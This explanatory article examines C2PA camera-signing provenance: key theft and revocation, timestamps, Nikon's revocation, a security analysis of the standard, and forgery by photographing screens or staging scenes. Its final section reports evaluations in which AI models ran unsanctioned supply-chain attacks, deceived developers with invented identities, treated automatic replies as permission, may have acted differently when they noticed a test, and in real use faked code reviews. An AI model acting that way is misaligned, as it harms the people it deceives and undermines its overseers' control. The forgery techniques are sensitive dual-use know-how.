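When an issuer learns that a thief has copied a camera's signing key, it can revoke the camera's certificate. By then the key may have signed thousands of genuine pictures and a few forgeries, and nobody can tell them apart by checking the signatures. The date in the manifest doesn't help, because a thief with the key can sign any date. For pictures taken before the theft to remain trusted, the photographer needs evidence of their age that doesn't depend on the key.

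### Bracketing a capture

Before signing, a camera can add an unpredictable number to the data, such as the latest value from a public service that publishes a new random number every minute. This gives the signature a "not before" time, because nobody could have signed that number before it was published.

To get a "not after" time, the photographer or the camera sends a hash of the signed file to an outside party, which records when the hash arrived. The outside party is usually a timestamp authority, which adds the current time to the hash, signs both and returns the result as a trusted timestamp. The authority receives only the hash, so it doesn't see the picture. C2PA uses RFC 3161, the common internet format for these timestamps, and C2PA (2025) describes separate trust lists for signers and timestamp authorities.

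If the service published the random number at time t₀ and the authority received the hash at time t₁, then

t₀ ≤ time of signing ≤ t₁.

The upper limit is more reliable. As long as the authority is honest, the file existed at t₁, whoever made it and with whatever device. The lower limit applies only to the signature, so someone with a stolen key can sign a ten-year-old picture of another collapsed bridge together with today's random number. The lower limit also doesn't prevent backdating, because old random numbers are public and a thief can use one from last month. After a key theft, the editor therefore has to rely on t₁.

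The hash that the photographer registers has to cover the signature as well as the picture, as it does with C2PA's usual timestamp. If it covered only the picture, a thief could register a forged picture, steal the key later and then sign the forgery.

### A key stolen on day 10 and revoked on day 40

Suppose a thief copies the key on day 10, and the issuer finds out and revokes the certificate on day 40. The table shows what happens to four files, depending on the date from which the issuer declares the certificate bad.

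| File | Registered | Certificate bad from day 40 | Certificate bad from day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, taken on day 5 | Day 5 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Forgery that claims day 5 | Day 20 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Genuine, taken on day 5 | Day 20 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Genuine, taken on day 20 | Day 20 | Accepted | Rejected |

The editor can trust the first photograph because only the photographer had the key on day 5. The editor can't tell the forgery from the third file, so has to reject both. Both are dated day 5, have a valid signature, and first reached an outside party on day 20. The photographer may have had no connection for two weeks, but the thief would give the same explanation. The editor has to reject the last photograph too, even though the photographer registered it at once and did nothing wrong.

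Under C2PA's rules, a manifest should stay valid when its certificate later expires or the issuer later revokes it, so validators compare the revocation date with the timestamp. This protects old photographs, but it also lets through forgeries signed with a stolen key unless the issuer backdates the revocation to the theft. Often the issuer knows only when someone noticed the theft. If the camera takes 50 pictures a day, moving the revocation date from day 40 back to day 10 invalidates 1,500 genuine pictures, and moving it to day 0 for safety invalidates another 500. For a camera with one of the Infineon chips that Roche broke, the issuer could hardly choose a date, because the flaw had been there for 14 years.

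C2PA also lets a camera fetch the issuer's signed confirmation that its certificate is still good and store it in the manifest, which helps validators that are offline. But on day 20 the issuer still believes the certificate is good, so the thief can obtain and include one too.

Since nobody knows when a theft will happen, the photographer's best protection is to register everything immediately. This adds little overhead, because a newspaper can combine the hashes of 10,000 pictures into a single 32-byte value and register that. C2PA also describes a time-stamp manifest, which anyone can add later as "proof of existence" for a file and its earlier manifest. An archive can use it to protect older signed pictures against future thefts.

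### Nikon's revocation

Early registration doesn't help if the camera could sign forgeries from the first day. Nikon's Z6III received C2PA signing and the multiple-exposure flaw in the same firmware, on 27 August 2025. A timestamp from 28 August shows that a file existed that day, but the file could already have been a forgery. This case is equivalent to a theft on day 0 in the table, so no row is safe.

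Because of the timeline, Nikon had to invalidate every certificate it had issued between the launch of the service and its suspension. In an email to owners, which PetaPixel published, Nikon warned that the credentials on their pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". The revocation removed that proof from early adopters' genuine photographs as well as from Horshack's image of a flying pug.

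Heise's *Photo news* reports that Nikon also switched off signature checking on its own website for all its cameras. Other verification sites kept accepting the forgeries. The software kit that many of these sites use could check for revocation, but PetaPixel reports that the available tools didn't do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his forgeries failed it. He then asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to switch the check on by default. In his opinion, Nikon had done everything it could.

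Heise thought that few false pictures had resulted, because hardly anyone used the system yet, and suggested that the system's members check one another's new firmware for such gaps. Those checks might have caught Nikon's mistake before launch, but they would not have made the verification sites detect a revocation.

Adobe's Inspect tool still accepted one of Horshack's forgeries months after the revocation, when Golaszewski and colleagues compared validators. They date the revocation to November 2025, but PetaPixel reported it in September. September fits better, because they write that more than six months had passed by the time of the test, and their summary is dated 23 April 2026.

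### The security analysis of C2PA

Adobe's tool was not breaking any rule, because C2PA does not require validators to check for revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues, of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and the company Hacker Factor, found this as part of what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard. The full analysis covers version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme.

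They measured C2PA against five goals. C2PA itself claims only that validators can detect tampering with the manifest, and changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The researchers added three goals that they consider essential:

- The camera and the validator agree on the timestamp.
- Validators that use the same version of the specification and the same trust lists agree with one another.
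- Validators detect a change anywhere in the file.

They conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five.

Part of the evidence comes from formal methods, which analyse a mathematical model of the system instead of trying attacks one by one. The researchers used CPSA, a program for analysing cryptographic protocols. The user describes which messages each party sends and what it checks on receipt. The attacker in the model can read, block and replace messages but can't break the cryptography. CPSA starts from something one party has observed, such as a validator accepting a photograph with a certain timestamp, and works out all the essentially different ways this could have happened. If the camera had a different timestamp in any of them, CPSA has found an attack without anyone having to think of it first.

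#### Replaceable timestamps

The camera signs the claim, and the authority then timestamps the signature, but nothing the camera signed refers to the timestamp. Anyone who has the file can therefore replace the timestamp with another. Researchers did this to a photograph, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site displayed the new date without a warning. Some conforming validators may also accept conflicting timestamps.

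An honest authority signs only the current time, so this attack can make a picture look newer but not older. To backdate a forgery, the attacker would still need a dishonest authority or an honest one's stolen key. Making a picture look newer can still do harm. In the timeline, an attacker who gets the surviving photograph on day 20 can replace its day-5 timestamp with a fresh one, and the copy then looks exactly like the forgery. The photographer can respond with a copy that has the original timestamp, if somebody kept one.

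As a remedy, the researchers suggest including timestamped statements among the assertions that the camera signs, so that nobody can remove them without breaking the signature. But a timestamp inside the signed data must be older than the signature, so it can't show that the camera signed before day 10. The photographer would still need an outer timestamp to show that.

#### Revocation checks

C2PA made revocation checks optional out of concern for privacy. A validator that does check may use only the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), with which it queries the issuer about a single certificate. The specification forbids certificate revocation lists, which a validator would download whole and search itself.

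Golaszewski and colleagues object to both rules, and their argument about privacy is the stronger one. With OCSP, the issuer can see which certificate somebody is checking, and on a Pixel each certificate belongs to a single picture. With a revocation list, the issuer learns only that somebody downloaded the list. But lists can get long. At roughly 40 bytes per certificate, revoking a year's certificates from one phone that signs 200 pictures a day would add about 3 megabytes. A thousand compromised phones would add 3 gigabytes, which is too much to download to check one picture.

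The finding that C2PA meets none of its goals depends a good deal on how validators handle revocation. Someone with a revoked key can change the picture, the manifest and the date, then re-sign everything, so a validator that ignores revocation fails all five goals. If nobody has compromised the camera, changing an assertion still breaks the signature. The researchers describe the underlying cryptography as "battle tested" and locate the faults in how C2PA puts it together.

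#### Validators and the conformance programme

The analysis also explains why certified validators contradict each other, sometimes even about whether AI generated a picture. Manifests lack information such as the version of the specification they follow, and C2PA's policies leave validators a lot of latitude. The conformance programme defined no security requirements for validators, so two products could both pass and still give different answers.

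Some signed files stopped validating within months, partly because their certificates had expired, yet US law requires people to keep election records for 22 months and certain financial records for 25 months. Trusted timestamps are supposed to prevent these failures by showing a validator that the certificate had not expired when the camera signed, but they are optional in C2PA.

The researchers report that version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

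That advice is sound for anyone who relies on one validator's green tick. A careful editor can get around several of the faults by forcing a revocation check, comparing two validators and asking the photographer for the original file. The study is a preprint, and its criticism of the conformance programme concerns a very early version. These caveats don't weaken the finding about the missing revocation check, because Horshack had found the same gap from the outside half a year earlier.

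### The Pixel's clock and Apple's time window

A photographer without a network connection can't reach an online timestamp authority, so Google built one into the Pixel 10. It uses a clock in a protected part of the phone's main processor, separate from the clock that the user can set in Android. The phone corrects this protected clock from a trusted source while online, and the clock keeps running offline as long as the phone has power. The phone can therefore sign a timestamp when the photographer takes a picture, even offline.

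This works well against certificate expiry, which is the purpose Google gives for it. It is much weaker after a compromise, because the timestamp comes from the device under suspicion. An attacker who took over the protected part of the processor could produce a timestamp on day 20 that is dated day 5, and might use the same break-in to get a false picture signed. To guard against this, the photographer also has to register the file with an outside party once there is a connection.

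Apple's Reference Image takes the time from outside the phone. Each phone requests a signed time token about every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one. When the photographer takes a reference image, the sensor signs this token together with the pixels, as Gregory explains, which gives the "not before" time. The phone then requests a second timestamp for the "not after" time. If the phone received its latest token at 14:00 and the second timestamp at 14:08, a picture taken at 14:07 can be dated to between 14:00 and 14:08.

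The window between the two timestamps grows without a connection, so a photographer who is offline from Monday to Thursday gets a window of three days. According to Engadget, Apple replaces an unusable first timestamp with 31 March 2026, before which the feature did not exist, and an unusable second timestamp with the time its servers develop the picture.

An attacker who controls iOS could give the sensor an old token or delay the second request. Either would widen the window, but the true time would still fall inside it, because the attacker can't get a future token early or obtain a backdated timestamp. This holds only if the sensor and Apple's time service are both trustworthy. The Pixel gives a more exact time than Apple's window, but that time is less reliable if somebody has broken into the phone. Apple's window still holds after such a break-in, although the editor then relies on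 Apple alone for both the signature and the time.

### Revoking every picture from one sensor

Apple's servers score each picture's data and keep a running score for the sensor that took it. If something looks wrong, Apple can revoke a single photograph or all photographs from that sensor, including those it has already authenticated. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication* (2026) reports, based on a test version of iOS, that Apple can also refuse to authenticate further pictures from that sensor.

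To do this, Apple has to know which pictures came from the same sensor. It keeps a private record linking them, in a service that, according to Engadget, has no access to the pictures. If the Pixel's single-use certificates work as described, Google has no such record and can't revoke all the forgeries from a phone after somebody exposes one.

Google could still revoke by date, but the damage would be severe. In the earlier example, an exploit worked for 131 days before the issuer shut out unrepaired phones. If 10 million phones took five signed pictures a day, revoking every certificate from that period would remove the proof from about 6.6 billion pictures, nearly all genuine. Apple's record avoids this, but a court could order Apple to hand it over, and an intruder could steal it. Google's choice may well be better for a photographer in danger.

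Revoking a whole sensor also invalidates pictures taken before the compromise, including the photograph from day 5. Apple could in principle spare pictures whose windows closed before the compromise, because every reference image carries its window. Finding the date of the compromise would again be hard, since a score that drifts over many pictures doesn't reliably show the day somebody tampered with the sensor. Apple could also revoke sensors by mistake. If it wrongly revoked one sensor in 100,000, then among 10 million phones, 100 photographers would lose every reference image they had taken.

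### Public logs with several witnesses

A thief could also steal a timestamp authority's signing key. The thief could then timestamp a forgery with any past date, and editors would have to doubt every timestamp from that authority.

A public append-only log of hashes, built like the logs in Certificate Transparency, removes much of this danger. If the log publishes a single hash covering all its entries at short intervals, and others keep the hash from day 5, nobody can add a forgery on day 20 and make it look like it was logged on day 5, even with the log's own key.

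The operator could still cheat by keeping two versions of the log and showing the editor one that nobody else sees. Separate organisations, called witnesses, guard against this. They fetch each new combined hash, check a short proof that the new log contains all of the old one unchanged, and sign the hash with the date. The editor then accepts an entry only if, say, three of five witnesses have signed. If each witness independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.12%. If all five run the same software and it has a flaw, the chance may be close to 5% again.

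The log helps establish only when a file existed. It accepts the hash of a forgery like any other, so it would not have kept the Z6III's early pictures trustworthy.

C2PA leaves outside timestamps optional. *CPP Core* (2026) would require one for every capture. It is a vendor's individual draft, and the IETF, which publishes internet standards, has not adopted it. The requirement would make the timeline work for anyone who is online. A photographer without a connection would get the timestamp late, and after a theft the picture would be in the same position as the third file in the table.

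Logs fail too, and the rules for website certificates show how validators might handle this. Apple distinguishes between retired and rejected logs. Receipts that a log issued before its retirement still count, and this rule keeps the photograph from day 5 valid. Receipts from a rejected log never count, as with Nikon's certificates.

Such rules work only if the validator has a recent list. Tong (2026), in *Question Regarding CT Log List Validity in Apple’s CT Policy*, notes that Chrome and Firefox stop requiring proof of logging if their list of logs is more than 70 days old. This is sensible for a browser, which might otherwise have to block most of the web. In a validator for photographs, the same rule would let an attacker turn off the check by blocking updates on the editor's computer for just over 70 days. It would be safer for the validator to report that it couldn't complete the check,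 so that the editor can try another computer.

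## Staged scenes and photographs of screens

Revocation and timestamps help against a compromised key or camera, but a forger can deceive the editor without compromising either. The forger could photograph a television showing an AI-generated bridge collapse, stage a real scene that looks like a collapse, or submit an unaltered photograph of a different bridge with a false caption. In each case, the camera works as intended and the validator reports the file as Trusted.

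### How well a photographed screen passes

To recapture an image, a forger displays it on a good television and photographs the screen with a signing camera on a tripod, keeping the screen's edges out of the frame. Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Scoop*. They digitally removed a wallet from a photograph, displayed the result on a television and photographed the screen. A forger can also recapture only part of a scene, for example by photographing a real person in front of a screen that shows a foreign city, so that the person appears to be there. Projectors, posters and life-size cardboard figures can serve the same purpose.

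The researchers showed 43 students 16 photographs, half of them originals and half photographs of a television, and asked which were which. The students knew what to look for, but they got only 50.15% right (95% confidence interval 45.9% to 54.4%), about what they would have scored by guessing. They viewed the photographs on a 14-inch laptop. A picture editor who enlarges the file on a good monitor might do better, while a reader who suspects nothing would probably do worse.

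Google acknowledges the problem in the help page for YouTube's "Captured with a camera" label, which Buchanan obtained for a video that no camera had captured. YouTube warns that someone could photograph another screen showing synthetic content, which it calls "air-gapping". Its rules exclude such recordings from the label, but YouTube relies on the camera's metadata, so it can apply the rule only if the camera detects the screen. YouTube expects camera makers to keep developing this detection and acknowledges that how sophisticated it is may vary in the near term.

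### Traces of a screen

Photographing a screen can produce broad stripes, called moiré, when the screen's pixels land on the camera sensor at nearly the same spacing as the sensor's own pixels. If the screen's pixels land 1.05 sensor pixels apart, the two grids line up again every 21 sensor pixels (1.05 divided by 0.05), which is also the spacing of the stripes. A forger can avoid the stripes by putting the camera slightly out of focus, which blurs the screen's pixel grid before it reaches the sensor but leaves the displayed picture recognisable.

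*Combined Flicker-banding and Moire Removal for Screen-Captured Images* (2026) treats moiré together with the bands that screen flicker causes in photographs. Many screens control brightness by switching their light on and off, for example 240 times a second, and most cameras read the sensor row by row. With a very short exposure, some rows therefore get more light than others. With an exposure of 1/60 of a second, every row gets exactly four flashes at that rate, and the bands disappear.

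A glass screen may also reflect the room, so the forger works in the dark or buys a television with an anti-reflective coating. Colours and contrast are harder to get right, because the picture usually goes through camera processing twice. Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating S-RAHA* that 4K and OLED screens weaken the traces that detection programs look for.

Such programs do well in the conditions they were designed for. Sood and colleagues review earlier research in which one program combined 136 measurements of blur, colour and texture and scored 97.2% on a set of smartphone pictures, though these had low resolution. Another needed only two measurements of how sharp edges blur and found more than 99% of recaptures, but its designers tested it only on LCD screens in controlled conditions. VeraSnap, a phone app that checks for screens at capture, detects them with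 at least 96% accuracy and a 5% false-alarm rate.

A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a newspaper. If 100 of 10,000 signed pictures are photographs of screens, a program that finds 96% of them also flags 495 genuine pictures. Somebody then has to investigate all 591 alarms, and about five out of six are false.

Performance on unfamiliar screens matters more, because the forger chooses the equipment. Liu and colleagues point out in their conference slides that most detection methods depend on prior knowledge of the screen and the camera. Some newer methods need only a few example pictures from a new pair of devices, but the editor has none from the forger's screen and camera.

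Detection programs can fail even when they are trained partly on pictures from the attacker's own camera and monitor, as Park, Vilesov and colleagues (2025) found in *Chimera*. A photograph of a screen normally contains traces of the screen. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how the screen and camera change a picture, then used it to train a second network that alters the forger's picture before it is displayed, so that the resulting photograph looks ordinary. According to the researchers, this can reduce the accuracy of leading recapture and deepfake detectors by more than 50%. The gain was smaller against both kinds of detector together, with the attack's success rate rising by about 15%.

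The signature does give the editor one advantage. Researchers have built software that removes moiré and flicker bands from finished pictures, but using it on a signed photograph would break the hard binding, so the forger has to get everything right before taking the picture.

Filming a screen also helps the forger by hiding traces of AI generation. *Through the Lens* (2025) tested deepfake detectors on videos filmed from several screens, and every detector became much less accurate. The best one would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video 84.5% of the time (its average AUC).

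*On-Device Watermarking* (2025) argues that detecting photographs of screens is a narrower and more tractable problem than detecting all AI-generated content. This is plausible, because new image generators appear all the time while the physical properties of screens change slowly. But both tasks are difficult, and Park and colleagues have shown that forgers can adapt to screen detection too.

### Measuring depth

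A television screen is flat, whatever picture it shows, so measuring depth can help detect a photograph of one. Some phones have a time-of-flight sensor, which sends out light and calculates the distance to each part of the scene from how long the light takes to return. If the picture shows a river valley but the sensor finds a flat surface one metre away, the camera was probably pointed at a flat image, such as one on a screen.

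Flatness alone is weak evidence of a screen, because walls and floors are flat too. Scoop, the system that Liu and colleagues built, therefore compares the sensor's depth map with one that an AI model estimates from the colour picture alone. For a real wall, both maps are flat. For a television showing a valley, the sensor's map is flat but the estimated one has depth, so Scoop highlights that region for the viewer. If the television's frame is visible, the model estimates the screen as flat and the maps agree. Scoop then raises no alarm, and none is needed because the viewer can see the television.

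The researchers tested Scoop on 122 scenes, including recaptures from three large televisions, a projector and cardboard figures. Scoop detected up to 94.81% of the recaptures with an iPhone 14 Pro but 74.03% with a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, where it also raised false alarms on 17.78% of ordinary scenes. The Samsung has a different type of depth sensor, which the researchers had to calibrate themselves.

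For the iPhone, they report a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, which is probably a slip for about 2%. The other three percentages match 73 of 77 recaptures, 57 of 77, and 8 of 45 ordinary scenes. One false alarm in 45 is 0.022 as a fraction, or 2.2%. (The paper counts 78 recaptures and 44 ordinary scenes, which gives the same total.)

At those rates, Scoop would help the editor a lot. In the earlier example, a valid signature had a likelihood ratio of 10. Two percent of fabrications had a valid signature, and photographs of screens made up 1.9 of those 2 percentage points. If the editor accepts only signed pictures that also pass Scoop, the ratio rises to about 98 with the iPhone's rates and about 28 with the Samsung's. Ending key theft raised it to only 10.5. These figures assume that forgers do not change their behavior.

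Forgers who know about the check have several ways around it. Liu and colleagues exclude documents, because a real contract is as flat as a picture of a forged one. They also exclude three-dimensional models, whose shape matches what the picture seems to show. For example, Scoop would probably pass a two-metre model of a 100-metre bridge, built at a scale of 1:50, because it mainly compares shapes. An editor who checked the measured distances would notice that the bridge was only two metres from the camera.

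Range is another limit. The phones' sensors reach about 8 metres, which Liu and colleagues consider enough for most indoor recaptures because very large screens are expensive. That is true for a wide lens. At distance d, a lens with an angle of view θ takes in a width of

w = 2d · tan(θ/2).

To fill a 70-degree field of view from 8 metres away, the forger needs a screen 11 metres wide. If a telephoto lens or digital zoom narrows the view to 13 degrees, 1.8 metres is enough, and an 85-inch television is slightly wider than that. At 8 metres, the depth sensor would get no useful measurement of the screen, just as it would get none of a real bridge 100 metres away.

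A forger can also show the colour camera and the depth sensor different things. In *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection*, Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara (2026) used an inexpensive optical filter to separate visible light from the depth sensor's infrared light. The camera photographed a face on a monitor while the sensor measured a physical object, such as a cheap cardboard shape. When they replaced the monitor with a printed picture, the attack defeated both programs that check depth and programs that look for traces of recapture in the image.

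As a defence, Ishizue and colleagues propose dual-pixel sensors, which many phones already use for focusing. Each pixel has two halves that receive light through opposite sides of the lens, like two eyes a few millimetres apart. Nearby objects appear shifted between the two views, which reveals their distance. Both views use the same light as the photograph, so a filter can't separate the depth measurement from the picture. In the researchers' tests, this caught every recapture and rejected no genuine picture. It may work less well for distant scenes, since a forger could in principle place a large lens between the screen and the camera to make the screen appear far away, as in a virtual-reality headset.

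### What Sony and Apple check

Sony already sells cameras with a depth check. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* states that a digital signature alone can't distinguish a real subject from a picture on a high-definition monitor, so the cameras also capture depth, using the same sensor and path of light as the picture. The technology comes from the autofocus, according to Digital Camera World's *Real cameras can actually fight AI fakes using autofocus*. This design should resist the filter that Ishizue and colleagues used, although nobody appears to have published a test.

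Sony promises "a high degree of accuracy" for its depth check but gives no error rates. The check runs on a paid validation site for news organisations, so a reader with an ordinary C2PA validator sees only the signature. A newspaper can publish a link to Sony's report, which is still a beta feature. One of Sony's signing cameras, the PXW-Z300 camcorder, does not support the depth check.

Apple guarantees that an iPhone's sensor took each reference image within a stated period. A photograph of a television can meet that guarantee. The AI model that scores the sensor data on Apple's servers doesn't obviously help, because a photographed screen also produces genuine sensor data. Apple could add depth data, but the depth sensor would become part of the trusted computing base, and Apple would have to protect its measurements as carefully as the pixels.

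### Staging a real scene

Depth data can't show that two actors in a real office are faking a bribe, because everything in the scene has its proper shape and distance. If a staged event and a genuine one send the same light into the lens, the camera records the same data for both, so an editor can only tell them apart with evidence from outside the recording.

A forger who stages a scene faces practical difficulties. Faking a bridge collapse, for example, would require a closed road, lorryloads of rubble, damaged vehicles and a crew, all in a place that looks like the real bridge. Somebody has to hire or buy these things, and the suppliers keep records. Local people can also see that the real bridge is still standing.

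Anyone who helps stage a scene could later reveal that it was staged. If each of n people independently has a 5% chance of revealing the secret within a year, the chance that it survives the year is 0.95<sup>n</sup>, which is 90% for two people but only 21% for 30. In practice, these chances are not independent, because one confession may prompt others, and shared loyalty or fear may keep everyone silent. The risk also depends on how much each participant knows, which may be very little if an AI recruits strangers online for small, separate tasks.

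On 17 November 1992, NBC's *Dateline* ran a report on General Motors pickup trucks, whose fuel tanks critics considered dangerous. It showed a staged crash in which a car hit one of the trucks, which burst into flames. NBC didn't tell viewers that the people running the test had fixed small rocket engines under the truck to ignite any leaking fuel. The crash and the fire were both real, so a signing camera would have recorded nothing false.

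The staging came to light after the editor of a car magazine criticised the programme and a reader told him about a firefighter who had witnessed the test. General Motors obtained video that firefighters had shot there and found the wrecked trucks in a junkyard. NBC's own film, viewed frame by frame, showed smoke before the impact. General Motors sued on 8 February 1993, and NBC apologised on air the next day, 84 days after the broadcast.

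The film contained a clue, but investigators had reason to look for it only because people and objects from the test still existed. A more careful forger would have burned the truck without the fire brigade present, which would have left fewer witnesses but been more dangerous.

### True pictures with false captions

Putting a false caption on a genuine photograph costs less than buying a television to photograph or building a film set. For example, someone could post a genuine photograph of a bridge that collapsed abroad five years ago as today's news. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites guidance in which national cybersecurity agencies acknowledge that C2PA doesn't prevent legitimate signers from signing misleading assertions. In the bridge example, the person who writes the caption doesn't have to sign it.

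Signing can help against this kind of deception if the old photograph still has its manifest. The signed date and place contradict the caption, so the editor can reject the story in seconds. With an unsigned copy, the editor can't make this check but may find the original by searching for earlier copies.

The person posting the picture will therefore delete the manifest, or photograph the old picture on a screen to give it a new one. The new manifest accurately shows today's date, because the camera did take a picture today. Faking the location takes slightly more effort. Liu and colleagues note that GPS doesn't work indoors and that cheap tools can fake its signal. Alternatively, the forger could take the screen to the bridge and photograph it there.

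Many false captions concern things that no manifest records, such as why the bridge fell or who was responsible. *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes*, by flyingpenguin, objects that people can also edit signed footage selectively or frame it deceptively. A close-up of one cracked pillar may make a sound bridge look ready to fall, and the signature protects the close-up just as it would protect a wider view.

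### Does signing only move forgery into the physical world?

One objection to camera signing is that it only moves forgery from the computer to the space in front of the lens. The description is fair for forgers who want a signature, but whether the move matters depends on its cost. A forger can choose the cheapest route, so the price of a signed fake is

price = min(stolen key, signing oracle, photographed screen, staged scene).

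A television and a signing phone might cost $2,000 together. If a program changes the picture on the television every ten seconds and triggers the phone's camera, they produce 8,640 signed fakes a day. At that rate, 100,000 pictures would take less than 12 days, and the equipment would cost two cents per picture. As long as this method works, stronger chips and faster security updates hardly raise the price of a signed fake, though they still stop thieves from signing as a particular photographer. The objection is then largely right, because forgers can switch to photographing screens at little cost.

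If the editor can reliably reject photographs of screens, and makers have blocked the cheaper digital methods, the forger has to stage something. If a small scene costs $5,000, a campaign that needs 1,000 different fakes would cost $5 million and involve thousands of people, any of whom might talk. Digital fakes would cost almost nothing and need no accomplices, so forcing the forger to stage scenes is a clear gain for the editor in this case.

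Someone who expects to make $10 million from a fall in a company's share price will readily pay $5,000 for a single fake. The editor still benefits, because a staged event has to happen at a particular place and time. Reporters can look for debris there, and a stranger may have filmed the event from another angle.

Few of these difficulties apply to staging a scene with two actors in an office. They need no debris and nobody else in the room, and the signature makes their film more convincing than an unsigned one. Signing also doesn't push forgers to stage scenes if the audience accepts unsigned pictures, because they can still make fakes on a computer.

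## How a capable AI adversary changes the cost of each attack

So far the forger has been a person or a small group who had to find a flaw, buy equipment or hire a crew. A capable AI could use the same methods, but the cost of each would change by a different amount. Expert knowledge, patient work and attacks on many targets at once would become cheap. Obtaining a particular photographer's camera, or a lorryload of rubble to stage a scene, would cost as much as before.

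| Attack | What AI makes cheap | What stays scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown software flaws | Reading code, testing ideas, writing exploits | Flaws in small, carefully checked components |
| Supply chain and update servers | Long deceptions under many false names | Use of the maker's update key |
| Physical key extraction | Know-how and analysis of measurements | The device, the laboratory and a pair of hands |
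| Issuer compromise | Moving through an office network | Unnoticed entry, and steps that staff must do in person |
| Staging | Plans, scripts and recruitment messages | Places, materials and people who keep quiet |

The evidence from 2026 comes from tests and incidents unrelated to photography. No published account describes an AI attacking a camera, its signing key or an issuer of camera certificates.

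### Unknown software flaws

To take over a fully updated phone, a forger needs a flaw that the maker hasn't fixed and usually doesn't know about. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

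In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. It built one set of exploits that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user root access. Buchanan needed root access to make Pixels sign his forgeries, but OpenAI does not name the operating system in its tests.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more modest results. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, set 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

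That conclusion is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's, partly because neither company says exactly what it means by "hardened". Irregular had also switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code, whereas OpenAI reports that Astra escaped one. Together, the results suggest that Astra can sometimes break well-protected products, but not reliably.

In one of Irregular's findings, Astra discovered that on an up-to-date mobile device, an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. A similar ability to alter stored photographs would not help a forger, because changing a signed file invalidates its signature, so the forger has to gain control before the phone signs the photograph.

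Cameras also stay in use for a long time compared with the pace of AI development. A photographer may keep one for five years. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models exceeded the trend. AISI cautions that the curve is not a forecast and that few of the tasks are very long. If the doubling continued at the same rate for only one more year, the length would grow almost sixfold.

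### Supply chains and update servers

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts harmful code into something the target will install, such as a software library or an update. If the code reached a camera maker's firmware unnoticed, the maker would sign the update, secure boot would accept it, and an attestation would correctly report approved software. Every camera that installed the update could become a signing oracle.

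A well-designed camera rejects firmware without the maker's signature, so breaking into the update server is not enough to install altered firmware. The attacker has to gain access to the update key or change the code before the maker signs it. One way to change the code is through the open-source libraries it uses, since strangers can propose changes to them.

Such an attack used to take a lot of human patience, but an AI could build trust with hundreds of maintainers at once. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression program used in many Linux systems. Other accounts, probably false, urged the maintainer to share control. In March 2024, an engineer noticed that logins were about half a second slow and found the backdoor Jia Tan had added.

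AISI tested whether Astra would try something similar when its only assignment was a cybersecurity test. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how other AI models simulated everything outside the agent, so it could do no real damage. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports five runs of each scenario, with a limit of 200 turns.

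The older GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used false accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, much as Jia Tan's supporters had pressured the maintainer. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

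The main doubt about the result is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and acted differently. OpenAI's own testing also suggested the opposite. In a test of whether models would attack the security systems around an assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Both results can be right because the two tests used different temptations. Staying within bounds in one kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a model will do so in another.

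AI agents have also tried this on real people. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against people and organisations outside the test. AISI had deliberately given them internet access. In one example quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, an agent proposed a manipulated change to a software project and a second agent pretended to have reviewed it, but the maintainer was not persuaded.

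### Breaking into a certificate issuer

A certificate issuer has an office network like other companies, and AISI's hardest test simulates an attack on such a network. The simulated network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional research company. It has separate sections for management and research, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automatic protection on its computers. The model starts without any login and has to gain administrator control over the research section. AISI did not plant a route to that target.

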